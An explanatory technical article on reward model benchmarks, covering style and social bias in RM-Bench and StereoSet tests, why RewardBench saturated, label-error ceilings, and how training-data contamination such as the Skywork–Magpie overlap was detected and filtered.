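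A reward model that always picked the more elaborately styled response, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100 on Easy, 50 on Normal and 0 on Hard. One that always picked the plainer response would score 0, 50 and 100. Both average 50, the same as random guessing. The gap between Easy and Hard measures how much style affects the model's choices, and Normal is the better guide to how well it judges content.

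The styles match only approximately, though. In Chat, the detailed rejected responses average 406 tokens and the detailed chosen ones 351, so a reward model that prefers longer responses scores slightly lower even in the Normal cells. Summarizing a wrong response could also remove the error that made it wrong.

### Hard accuracy, then and now

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average but scored 46.6% on Hard, where 13 of the top 20 models were below 50%. On the Hard items in mathematics and code, it scored only 28.4% and 30.7%, which means it picked the wrong response more than two-thirds of the time.

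| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 40M version | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted by length | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 61.7 |

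The first three rows date from RM-Bench's release. The fourth is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, a later model trained on 40 million preference pairs. Wang and colleagues reproduce its scores. The model's Hard accuracy is twice that of the 2024 leader. A new bias towards short answers can't explain the gain, because accuracy on Easy and Normal rose too.

Generative judges have also improved. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 88.2 for an eight-billion-parameter judge that reasons before giving its verdict. In the paper's comparison, generative judges do better than scalar reward models on Hard items and worse on Easy ones.

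The last two rows of the table show how far Hard accuracy can rise without better judgement. Wang and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on about 74,500 preference pairs, then trained it again with weights based only on length. The weight of a pair was

$$\rho = 0.97 - 2.5\,z,$$

where $z$ says how much longer the chosen response is than the rejected one, measured in standard deviations from the average difference. Pairs more than one standard deviation from the average kept a weight of 1. When $z$ exceeds about 0.4 the weight turns negative, and the team's procedure handles a negative weight by swapping the pair's labels. The second model therefore learned from many pairs in which the shorter response had become the chosen one.

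Hard accuracy rose by 30 points to 72.0, slightly above SOLAR's 69.4, the highest Hard score among Liu and colleagues' top 20. Easy accuracy fell by 41 points, Normal accuracy fell slightly, and the RewardBench 2 score fell from 74.0 to 64.6. The team did only one run and didn't tune the strength of the reweighting, so weaker reweighting might lower these scores less. But someone who looked only at Hard accuracy would have thought the second model was much better. SOLAR also scored higher on Hard than on Easy at release.

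The length rule was a baseline for the paper's main method, which estimates how each training pair affects the loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard items and weights the pair accordingly. Over five runs, the main method raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points, but lowered Easy accuracy by 14.0 points and the RewardBench 2 score by 1.4. Part of the change on RM-Bench is desirable, since a reward model that ignored style would score about the same on Easy, Normal and Hard items. The Chat results came close to this, going from 90.5, 73.2 and 29.9 on the three levels to 65.5, 74.3 and 65.9.

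However, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 on harmless prompts that sound alarming. For these prompts, the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is often a short refusal, so a model that has learned to penalise length will favour the refusal. The method also used RM-Bench's own items to set the weights, so RM-Bench is a lenient test of it.

### Authors, planted errors and fairness between entrants

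Style can also reveal which model wrote a response. If a reward model favours text from its own model family, that preference acts like another style bonus in the inequality above. The bonus cancels when the same model wrote both responses. But if a Llama model wrote the chosen response and a Qwen model wrote the rejected one, the bonus would raise the score of a reward model built on Llama and lower the score of one built on Qwen. Two reward models that judge quality equally well could then rank differently because of which models' responses the benchmark's builders used.

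Nine of the 21 models in Malik and colleagues' main results for RewardBench 2 have "Llama" in their names, so a benchmark that favored or penalized text written by Llama models would shift the scores of almost half of them in the same direction. RM-Bench mostly avoids this problem, except in its 284 items with harmful prompts, where GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and a Llama model wrote every rejected one. A small bias would affect rankings most when models' scores are close.

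Planted errors raise a similar concern, since reward models seem to detect them more easily than natural errors, the ones language models make on their own. If a developer creates training data by having a model add errors to good answers, the resulting reward model is trained on the kind of error that a benchmark with planted errors contains. It could then rank above another that is better at detecting natural errors. The Chat items in RM-Bench carry this risk, while its mathematics and code items use natural errors.

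### Are higher-ranked reward models less socially biased?

A response can also gain or lose points because of the people it mentions. The benchmarks described so far hardly test for this, so a high rank is little evidence of low social bias unless models with better judgement also tend to be less biased. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested whether they are, using 16 dedicated reward models and 11 policies trained with direct preference optimization, whose output probabilities can serve as scores.

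The main test of bias uses StereoSet, a dataset of short contexts with alternative continuations. Ghazaryan and Dönmez made 2,123 pairs, each with one continuation that expresses a stereotype about race, profession, gender or religion and one that reverses it. They could compare the results with RewardBench scores for 24 of the models, whose scores ranged from 47.8 to 95.0. The table gives Spearman correlations between those scores and each measure. In the StereoSet rows, a positive value means that higher-ranked models tend to prefer the continuation that reverses the stereotype more often.

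| Measure | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| StereoSet, all pairs | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| StereoSet, race | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| StereoSet, religion | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| StereoSet, gender | −0.37 | 0.18 |

Higher-ranked models did better on race and religion, but for gender, neither correlation is statistically significant. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 clearly preferred the gender stereotype and none clearly preferred its reverse. The counts for profession were the same.

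A single bias score can hide differences between categories. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 preferred the stereotyped continuation in 51% of all pairs, which looks neutral, but the share was 64% for gender, 58% for profession, 43% for race and 40% for religion.

The results also depend on the test. The Winogender dataset changes only the pronouns in sentences about people at work. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns on Winogender, but it chose the gender stereotype in two-thirds of the StereoSet pairs. Across the 24 models, the size of the gender preference on Winogender barely correlated with the RewardBench score (−0.09).

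Ghazaryan and Dönmez note that the correlations for race and religion come mostly from differences between model families and vanish when each model is compared only with others from its own family. A developer who switches to a higher-ranked model in the same family should therefore not expect less racial or religious bias.

A reward model can even avoid stereotypes for a superficial reason. In a further test, each model chose between a stereotyped continuation that fitted the context and an irrelevant sentence. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which avoided stereotypes most strongly of the five models the study examined in depth, preferred the irrelevant sentence in 56% of pairs. The other four preferred the fitting continuation in 87 to 95%. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, InternLM2-7B-Reward behaved like the other four, and its overall preference for reversing stereotypes disappeared.

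## Why did RewardBench saturate, and what makes later benchmarks harder?

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. RewardBench reached that state within about nine months of its launch. According to Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, the top score rose from 86% at launch in March 2024 to over 95% by December.

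Scores from different dates are comparable only if they use the same formula. The 2024 paper included Prior Sets at half weight, whereas Wang describes the score as the average of the four main sections. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, which led the 2024 table with 89.0, would score 90.8 under the second formula. The later leaders still score several points higher.

### Why the scores rose

Some items were too easy from the start. Lambert and colleagues report that small reward models had already solved some subsets completely. In the Chat section, 13 of their top 20 models scored at least 95%, and the model in third place overall had the highest score, 99.4%. Chat could therefore hardly help to rank the leading models. A perfect Chat score would have raised ArmoRM's four-section average by only 0.8 points, while a perfect score on Chat Hard, where it scored 76.8%, would have raised it by 5.8.

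Reward models also improved. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and newer benchmarks. Models that scored higher on RewardBench generally scored higher on the others too. But as RewardBench scores went from about 80 to above 90, scores on the other benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes stayed flat and sometimes fell. Better judgement therefore explains the last ten points less well than it explains the earlier gains.

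The third cause is training that suited the benchmark. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had learned from very similar data, so one data mixture that happened to fit the benchmark could raise most of the leaderboard's scores at once. Wang points to a more specific problem in Chat Hard, where GPT-4 labelled many of the subsets. Reward models trained on GPT-4's labels performed differently on those subsets than on the ones people labelled, which suggests that the models had learned GPT-4's stylistic preferences.

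Malik and colleagues also found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for outside developers' models than for models they had trained themselves. They suspect that the outside models had been fitted too closely to the first benchmark. A developer can do this without intending to cheat, by trying ten training recipes and keeping the one with the best RewardBench score. No study has measured how much of the rise in RewardBench scores each cause explains.

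### What a saturated test can still show

RewardBench can still identify a weak reward model. In Liu and colleagues' Skywork comparison, eight models with RewardBench scores between 84 and 91 all scored below 69 on RewardBench 2, while another eight with RewardBench scores from 93.0 to 95.1 all scored above 71. Within the stronger group, however, the Spearman correlation between the two benchmarks is only 0.26.

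INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B leads the stronger group on RewardBench, 1.4 points ahead of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. On the six other benchmarks, the Skywork model is ahead by 1.7 to 10.7 points. The Skywork model's developers ran the comparison, but someone who looked only at RewardBench would have no reason to suspect that the smaller model scored higher on the others.

RewardBench 2's safety items do little to rank the leading models, which score around 90% on them, but they can still reveal when a model has gotten worse. *VERA* (2026) describes a method for adapting language model judges to new preference data, without any training aimed at safety. After this adaptation, the average accuracy of a judge with eight billion parameters fell from 81.4% to 50.4% on the safety items.

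### The arithmetic of three rejected responses

Part of the difficulty of later benchmarks comes from their format. Suppose a reward model wins 90% of comparisons between one chosen and one rejected response. If its errors were independent, it would beat three rejected responses with probability

$$0.9^3 = 0.729,$$

so its accuracy would fall by 17 points without any comparison becoming harder.

In practice, the errors are correlated because all three comparisons share a prompt and a chosen response. A reward model that misreads the prompt, or scores the chosen response too low, will tend to lose several of them together. Suppose it always ranks the chosen response first on 80% of prompts and scores responses at random on the other 20%. Its pairwise accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, and its accuracy with four responses is still 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85%. In general, if pairwise accuracy is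 90%, four-response accuracy can range from 70%, when no prompt has more than one lost comparison, to 90%, when every prompt with a lost comparison loses all three.

Measurements on RMB fit this reasoning. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model that produces a distribution of scores for each response, and ranked responses by their average score. On helpfulness, accuracy fell from 80.0% with two candidates to 68.2% with three, while independence would predict 64.0%. On harmlessness, it fell from 74.5% to 62.5%, while independence would predict 55.5%.

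RewardBench 2's four-response format can't account for the whole drop in scores from RewardBench. A model with INF-ORM's pairwise accuracy of 95.1% would get at least 85.3% of four-response items right, even if no two of its errors fell on the same item. INF-ORM averages only 74.5% on the five domains that use this format, so the individual comparisons must be harder too.

Later benchmarks are harder partly because they contain subtler errors, such as RM-Bench's one-word changes and the unprompted mistakes in RewardBench 2. They also test new skills, such as obeying a precise constraint, which no section of RewardBench specifically tested. Unseen prompts don't make the questions themselves harder, but they remove the advantage of a reward model that has already been exposed to the questions.

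### RewardBench 2 at its launch

When RewardBench 2 appeared in June 2025, models scored about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, had the best average at 77.2, followed by the scalar reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B at 76.7. On precise instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest at 55.3%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 54.4%. Every other model in Malik and colleagues' main table scored below 50%.

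Wang considers the precise instructions domain unnecessarily hard, because people rarely need an answer that avoids the letter "u". INF-ORM averages 76.5 over all six domains but would average 83.4 without this one, so the domain accounts for about 7 of the 19 points INF-ORM lost in moving from RewardBench. The constraints are artificial, but checking whether a text meets a stated requirement is an ordinary part of judging it.

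Wang also found it hard to believe that Gemini 2.5 Flash came first while a preview of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro came 23rd. Flash scored 81.1% in mathematics and Pro 53.4%. In the published results that *VERA* reproduces, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 89.8% in mathematics and 79.5 overall, above Flash's launch score. Wang's doubts about the earlier figure therefore seem justified, although the change could come from the model version or the way it was tested.

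### The best scores in 2026

Later in 2025, Liu and colleagues raised the best score to 86.5 with the scalar reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M. The standard version, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reached 85.0 with a generative judge that follows a written evaluation procedure and consults checklists or runs code when needed. The judge's underlying model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 81.1 without the procedure. The judge scored 86.0 when given extra material for individual items, such as specific constraints, but that is an easier test than the standard one.

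Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Rubrics* that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 86.8 with written guidance for each domain. They developed this guidance, called Eval-Skill, on 100 items per domain and tested it on the rest, leaving out Ties, so the score isn't directly comparable with the 86.5 for the full benchmark. The table compares their results with the highest score in each domain among the leading models at launch.

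| Domain | Best at launch, 2025 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone, 2026 | With Eval-Skill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 55.3 | 45.0 | 76.1 |
| Factuality | 82.9 | 69.1 | 84.4 |
| Mathematics | 81.1 | 70.7 | 84.7 |
| Focus | 97.6 | 88.6 | 92.3 |
| Safety | 96.9 | 68.0 | 96.4 |

Precise instructions still separate models most clearly, and Factuality and Math also leave room for improvement. The best models are close to saturating Focus and Safety. The score of 76.1 for precise instructions is rough because only 60 test items remained, each worth 1.7 points.

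Part of the 28-point gain on Safety probably comes from a pattern in the data rather than better judgement. The chosen response declines the request in every item of that domain, and a hundred examples are enough to show this. Even a simpler version of the guidance brought the judge to 95.4%. A judge without guidance may lose points because it applies a different standard for which requests should be answered.

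Some higher published scores come from easier versions of the benchmark. *RM-OPD* (2026), for example, splits each four-response item into three separate pairs. *VERA* warns that its Ties scores, and any averages that include them, aren't comparable with published ones, because it asks judges to select an answer and ignores the margins between scores.

### Ceilings set by ability and ceilings set by labels

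A benchmark's ceiling is below 100% if some of its labels are wrong. Wang estimates that about 95% of RewardBench's labels are correct, in which case a perfect judge would score 95% and a higher score would require agreeing with mistakes. If a share $e$ of the pairs have the wrong label, and a reward model picks the truly better response with probability $a$ regardless of whether the label is right, its measured accuracy is

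$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

The second term covers the cases in which the model's error happens to match the label's error. Wrong labels lower the ceiling and also squeeze the scores together:

| True accuracy | Measured with 5% wrong labels | Measured with 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 66.0% |
| 80% | 77.0% | 62.0% |

When 30% of labels are wrong, a 20-point difference in true accuracy shrinks to 8 points in measured accuracy, and good models cluster in the 60s. Scores on PPE's human votes clustered similarly at first. The older open reward models in the Skywork comparison score between 59% and 64% on those votes, and GPT-4o scores 67.7%.

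Calling a human vote "wrong" mostly means that another person would have chosen differently. *Diffusion Reward Models* cites an agreement rate of about 63% between annotators on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. It also reports opposing overall preferences in 45.6% of cases in MultiPref, where several people judged each pair, but complete agreement on harmlessness in 87.1%.

Disagreement among annotators also limits how well any judge can score. If two annotators agree 63% of the time, the best possible judge, which always sides with the majority, would match a single annotator's pick in 63% to 75.5% of cases. The lower figure applies if about a quarter of the pairs are unanimous and the rest are coin flips, and the higher one applies if every pair is equally contested. PPE's votes come from different people and prompts, so its ceiling may differ.

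Scores from newer models help distinguish the two kinds of ceiling. On RM-Bench, the best average rose from 70.1 in 2024 to 96.0 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, so the early scores were low because the reward models were weak. Weak models also explain the low early scores on precise instructions, where a program checks the labels and the best score has risen by about 20 points. On PPE's human votes, the best judge scored 68.6% in 2024 and the same Skywork model scores 79.8%, so the early scores in the 60s weren't at the ceiling either. Disagreement among voters must still keep that ceiling below 100%, but the scores so far don't show where it is.

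### Languages, images, retrieval and agents

Other benchmarks are harder because they test material that general benchmarks omit. M-RewardBench (2024) translates RewardBench into more than 20 languages and adds a test of translation quality. Wang points out that it also inherits RewardBench's flaws. Malik and colleagues list VL-RewardBench (2024), which tests judgements about responses to images as well as text, and RAG-RewardBench (2024), which covers answers that draw on retrieved documents.

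*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. It contains 1,136 pairs of possible next steps or plans in settings such as websites, Minecraft and travel planning. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 61.6%. On web pages with deceptive pop-ups, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the safe response only 15% of the time, far below chance.

The team had used three small models to filter out easy pairs. All three scored below 50% on the finished benchmark, and two of them had the lowest scores of all. The filtering removed pairs these models could judge correctly, which may partly explain their low scores.

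A high rank on a general benchmark doesn't guarantee a good result on a specialised one. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests judgements of long reports written by AI research agents. Each item has two to four reports, all within 10% of each other in length. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, chose the better of two reports in 68.1% of cases, compared with 81.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 91.9% for GPT-4.1.

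GPT-4.1 fell to 60.1% on items with three reports, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to 91.3%, so adding candidates affects judges differently. Gemini's results call for some caution because the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied many of the original ratings. PhD holders and doctoral students then checked the items, but they removed only those on which they completely disagreed with the AI ratings.

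## Can training data be chosen or contaminated so that the score rises?

The prompts, responses and labels in reward model benchmarks are usually public so that anyone can check the results. This means developers can also train on this data, by accident or on purpose. Overlap between a benchmark's items and a reward model's training data is usually called contamination. A score can also rise without any overlap if a developer chooses training data that happens to suit the benchmark, or tests many versions of a model and publishes the one with the highest score.

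### Copied items, suitable data and repeated tests

Training on benchmark questions and their answers can raise scores a great deal. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on six benchmarks. The version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5%, while the one trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each complete benchmark averaged 53.3%. On two of the six, the contaminated version also beat a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples. These models answer questions rather than judge responses, but a reward model could memorize labelled pairs in much the same way.

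Training data can also raise a model's score on a benchmark without containing the benchmark's items. For the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper, Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and scored every model on seven benchmarks. The table shows four of the results.

| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
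| Infinity-Preference | 88.1 | 61.0 | 67.3 |
| Magpie Air | 87.8 | 60.2 | 66.8 |
| OLMo 2 1B preference mix | 84.2 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| Magpie Ultra | 68.1 | 40.0 | 55.5 |

A developer who looked only at RewardBench would choose Infinity-Preference over the OLMo 2 mix. That choice gains 3.9 points on RewardBench and loses 5.7 on RewardBench 2.

Testing many versions of a reward model and reporting the best result raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. If chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of ten will score on average 0.77 points above its true level, and the best of a hundred 1.25 points above. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts in machine learning tasks, distinguishes this from data leaks because the information comes from the test results. Comparing the training data with the benchmark therefore can't reveal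 it.

The first Skywork paper, *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), openly reports a comparison of eight loss functions on RewardBench. The scores ran from 87.6 to 93.8, with the top four within 0.4 points. The standard Bradley-Terry loss came first, so the search didn't lead to an unusual choice of loss. The team later filtered its training data again and added other pairs, which raised the larger model's score from 93.8 to 96.8. They held that version back for further testing and wrote that they couldn't tell whether such scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

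### How the Skywork overlap came to light

In September 2024, Skywork AI released a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs from seven public sources. A 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on it took first place on RewardBench. Nearly three-quarters of the pairs came from Magpie datasets. Developers make such data by giving a chat model the formatting that normally surrounds a user's message, without the message. The model writes a plausible request and then answers it. The reward model ArmoRM, an earlier RewardBench leader, had selected the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets.

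Since a language model had written the Magpie prompts, nobody expected them to contain test questions. But Nathan Lambert, the lead author of RewardBench, found that some did. He published the evidence as natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, together with the script that found it. The script lists every run of 7 to 13 consecutive words in the RewardBench prompts and looks for the same runs in the Skywork prompts. Its overlap score counts the shared runs. If two prompts share one unbroken passage of $L$ words, with $L$ at least 13 and no repeated phrases, the score is

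$$\sum_{n=7}^{13} (L-n+1) = 7L - 63.$$

The highest score, 2,128, corresponds to a matching passage of 313 words from a request to play a version of "20 Questions" about the user's personality. The next two scores, 350 and 294, correspond to matches of 59 and 51 words, which also can't be accidents at that length.

The script reported 673 matches among RewardBench's 2,985 prompts. The mathematics subset, math-prm, had 233 matches among 447 prompts, and the code subsets had 297 among 984. The six programming languages had between 44 and 53 matches each, probably because the same fifty or so tasks matched once per language. The script searches each source separately and can count a prompt more than once, so there may be fewer than 673 distinct matching prompts.

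Most of the Skywork prompts that matched RewardBench came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert suspected that Meta had trained Llama on some of these prompts and that the model reproduced them when asked to invent a user's request. The origin of each prompt remained unclear. Some of RewardBench's LLMBar prompts had come from Alpaca, a popular training dataset, so the same text could have reached both Skywork's data and RewardBench without anyone copying the benchmark.

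Lambert added a flag to the leaderboard for models known to have trained on the dataset, and released a cleaned copy with every match removed. Skywork AI also released a cleaned version, v0.2. Ghazaryan and Dönmez report that this version removed 4,957 pairs, and they describe the resulting benchmark score as decontaminated. But Skywork AI removed only the matches from Magpie Ultra, and the script still found 460 matching RewardBench prompts in v0.2.

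### Did the overlap raise the score?

A shared run of seven words doesn't prove copying. "What is the sum of the solutions" is seven words long and could begin hundreds of different algebra problems. The Skywork figures suggest that many matches were stock phrases like this one. Removing 4,957 training pairs reduced the number of matching RewardBench prompts by only 213, or one for about every 23 pairs. Stock phrases would explain such a high ratio, which copied questions would rarely produce.

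The script also compares only prompts. A Skywork pair could contain a RewardBench question but different responses, so training on it wouldn't reveal which benchmark response was labelled better.

When Liu and colleagues retrained their models on v0.2, the scores went up:

| Section | 8B, v0.1 | 8B, v0.2 | 27B, v0.1 | 27B, v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
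| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Both models improved on Reasoning, which had about four-fifths of the matches. The team also removed every pair with a match, and the results hardly changed. The team suggests that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's. The earlier table fits that explanation, since training on Magpie Ultra alone gave one of the lowest RewardBench scores of the 39 datasets.

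After the training data was cleaned, the smaller model's average on the seven benchmarks in the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper fell from 70.1 to 69.1, while the larger model's rose from 70.5 to 71.2. There is no sign that the overlap put Skywork's models at the top of the leaderboard.

### One dataset behind many entries

Liu and colleagues ran the same script on two other popular datasets and found that both overlapped with RewardBench, as Skywork's data did. In Preference 700K, 15,349 training prompts matched 800 RewardBench prompts, and in Nectar, 2,394 training prompts matched 381. ArmoRM, the model used to label the Magpie pairs, was trained on Preference 700K.

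Any flaw in a popular dataset spreads to the models that developers build from it. Of RewardBench's top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B as an extension of Skywork's eight-billion-parameter reward model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez note that INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the highest scorer in their study, shares training data with the Skywork model. High scores from twenty related models are weaker evidence for a training method than high scores from twenty independent ones, and when related models agree on an item, the agreement may only reflect their shared base model or training data.

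Malik and colleagues see the weaker agreement between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 for outside models, described earlier, as a possible sign of "metric capture", or fitting models to the measure itself. The evidence is suggestive, but the team trained its own models with one code library and two data mixtures, which could also make their scores more consistent. One mixture, Skywork's, helped most on staying on topic and on safety, while the other helped more on factuality. Models trained on Skywork's data therefore learned something that carried over to a benchmark with mostly new prompts.

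### Skywork-Reward-V2 and its 26 million pairs

Skywork AI released its next series, Skywork-Reward-V2, in July 2025. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and filtered them in two stages.

In the first stage, people checked pairs with the help of search engines and language models. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had checked. The team trained a reward model on the results and collected more pairs like the ones it got wrong. Eight rounds of this produced roughly a million pairs.

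In the second stage, which was automated, the team trained a separate reward model only on human-checked pairs, and kept a public pair if its label agreed with that model and with at least one other automatic judge. The team kept 26 million pairs in total. The flagship model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, also trained on pairs from the 14 million that were discarded, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped.

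Skywork AI's flagship ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks. It averaged 88.6, compared with 73.8 for INF-ORM, the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) considered this too good to be true because the flagship had gained on every benchmark at once, even though earlier models' scores on some of them barely correlated. Skywork AI hadn't released the training data, and the first version of its paper didn't test a policy trained with the reward model.

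### Removing an instruction that shouldn't matter

Without the data, Wang looked for indirect evidence in JudgeBench. Its 154 knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, such as "KKKKK". The instruction helps a program extract the answer but has nothing to do with the question. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses, which still contained the answer. A reward model that judges the content should score about the same after these deletions.

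| Skywork reward model | Points lost | Accuracy before the deletion | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B 40M (flagship) | 13.6 | 80.5 | 66.9 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 5.9 | 69.5 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B v0.2 | 5.8 | 59.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B v0.1 | 5.5 | 58.5 | 53.0 |
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

The flagship fell below the standard version, which had trained on less data. This suggests that the flagship's extra training made it depend on JudgeBench's wording, and that this dependence produced its lead on these questions.

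The probe is small, though. The flagship lost 21 items and the standard version lost 7. If 30 verdicts changed in the flagship and 20 in the standard version, chance alone would give the difference between their losses a standard deviation of about 7 items. The observed difference of 14 would be about two standard deviations, which is notable but not overwhelming. All five models also lost accuracy after the deletion, possibly just because the repeated letters help a reward model find the final answer.

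Even a real dependence on the wording wouldn't prove that the model had trained on JudgeBench, because the team could have collected other multiple-choice data with the same instruction. Lambert argues more generally that large changes in score on altered test items don't confirm contamination. Wang likewise concludes only that the flagship possibly trained on benchmark data.

### The developers' evidence

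The current version of the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper answers some of these doubts. Liu and colleagues used Lambert's script to remove training examples that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched for runs of 5 to 13 words in the responses as well as the prompts, and a language model judged all the new matches to be common phrases.

The 13-word filter should have flagged any training prompt that contained the five-letter instruction from Wang's probe, because one sentence of that instruction is 15 words long. But the team also checked the matches by hand and classed about 23% as false alarms. A prompt with the same instruction but an unrelated question could have been classed as a false alarm and kept in the data. The filter therefore makes copied JudgeBench questions less likely but does not rule out training on the same template.

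The paper now also includes training results. The team used four Skywork reward models to train two policies with reinforcement learning, then averaged the policies' scores on four tests of open-ended answers.

| Reward model used for training | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork 8B v0.2 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B v0.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
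| V2 Qwen3 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The standard V2 model gave the best result with both policies. It also matched human choices on 81.2% of an internal set of comparisons, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. Overfitting to benchmarks alone is unlikely to produce such gains. But these tests leave out the flagship, which had the large drop in Wang's probe, so they support the V2 data and training method more than the flagship's extra points.

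RewardBench 2 provides a further check because it came out in June 2025, after most of the development was done. The standard model scored about seven points higher on it than the model that led at launch. *One Bias After Another*, published in March 2026, reports that the standard model still led the leaderboard.

The base model is another possible source of contamination. When trained on the same preference data, the version built on Llama 3.1 8B averages 85.8 and the one built on Qwen3 8B averages 79.3. Wang suspects that Llama may have seen benchmark material before the preference training began. Llama 3.1 is older than JudgeBench and RM-Bench, so it can't have learned their response pairs, but it could have seen the older questions that those pairs answer. A version built on Gemma 2 9B averages 82.8, so the high scores don't depend on Llama alone.

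Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found that some public base models can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. Giving no credit for the leaked items changed the models' ranking. The study covers language model benchmarks, but a reward model built on a contaminated base model can still be contaminated even if its preference dataset is clean.

### Better filters

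Matching words fails as soon as someone rewords a question. Take these two prompts:

- "A train leaves Leeds at 9 a.m. and travels at 60 miles per hour. When does it reach York, 30 miles away?"
- "York is 30 miles from Leeds. If a train sets off at nine in the morning at 60 mph, when will it arrive?"

Two prompts can ask the same thing without sharing a run of even five words. Wang points out that shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question, or writing "a." instead of "A)", can have the same effect. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that reworded test items can inflate scores just as exact copies can. Checking for shorter runs would catch more rewording but also flag more stock phrases.

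Newer filters try to compare meaning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combined word matching with a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, and used a language model to judge whether each suspicious example was a paraphrase, a leaked answer or merely similar in style. It checked the training data against 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 examples. These made up only about 0.09% of the data but matched 6% of the benchmark questions.

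*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses a contamination filter designed to reduce false alarms. If a training prompt shares only some of its wording with a benchmark text, the filter removes it only when the two also share something specific, such as a quoted title or a named person. The filter removed 27 of 12,999 prompts.

Even a perfect filter would remove only copied items. Developers could still choose training data that suits a benchmark and test against it as often as they like.

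### Disclosure labels

To flag a model as contaminated, leaderboard maintainers need to know what it was trained on. In the leaderboard discussion *add more contaminated models to the list*, arielgera proposed adding models whose own descriptions listed Skywork v0.1 as training data. Another participant questioned two of them because their developer had said they weren't contaminated. The maintainers accepted the list.

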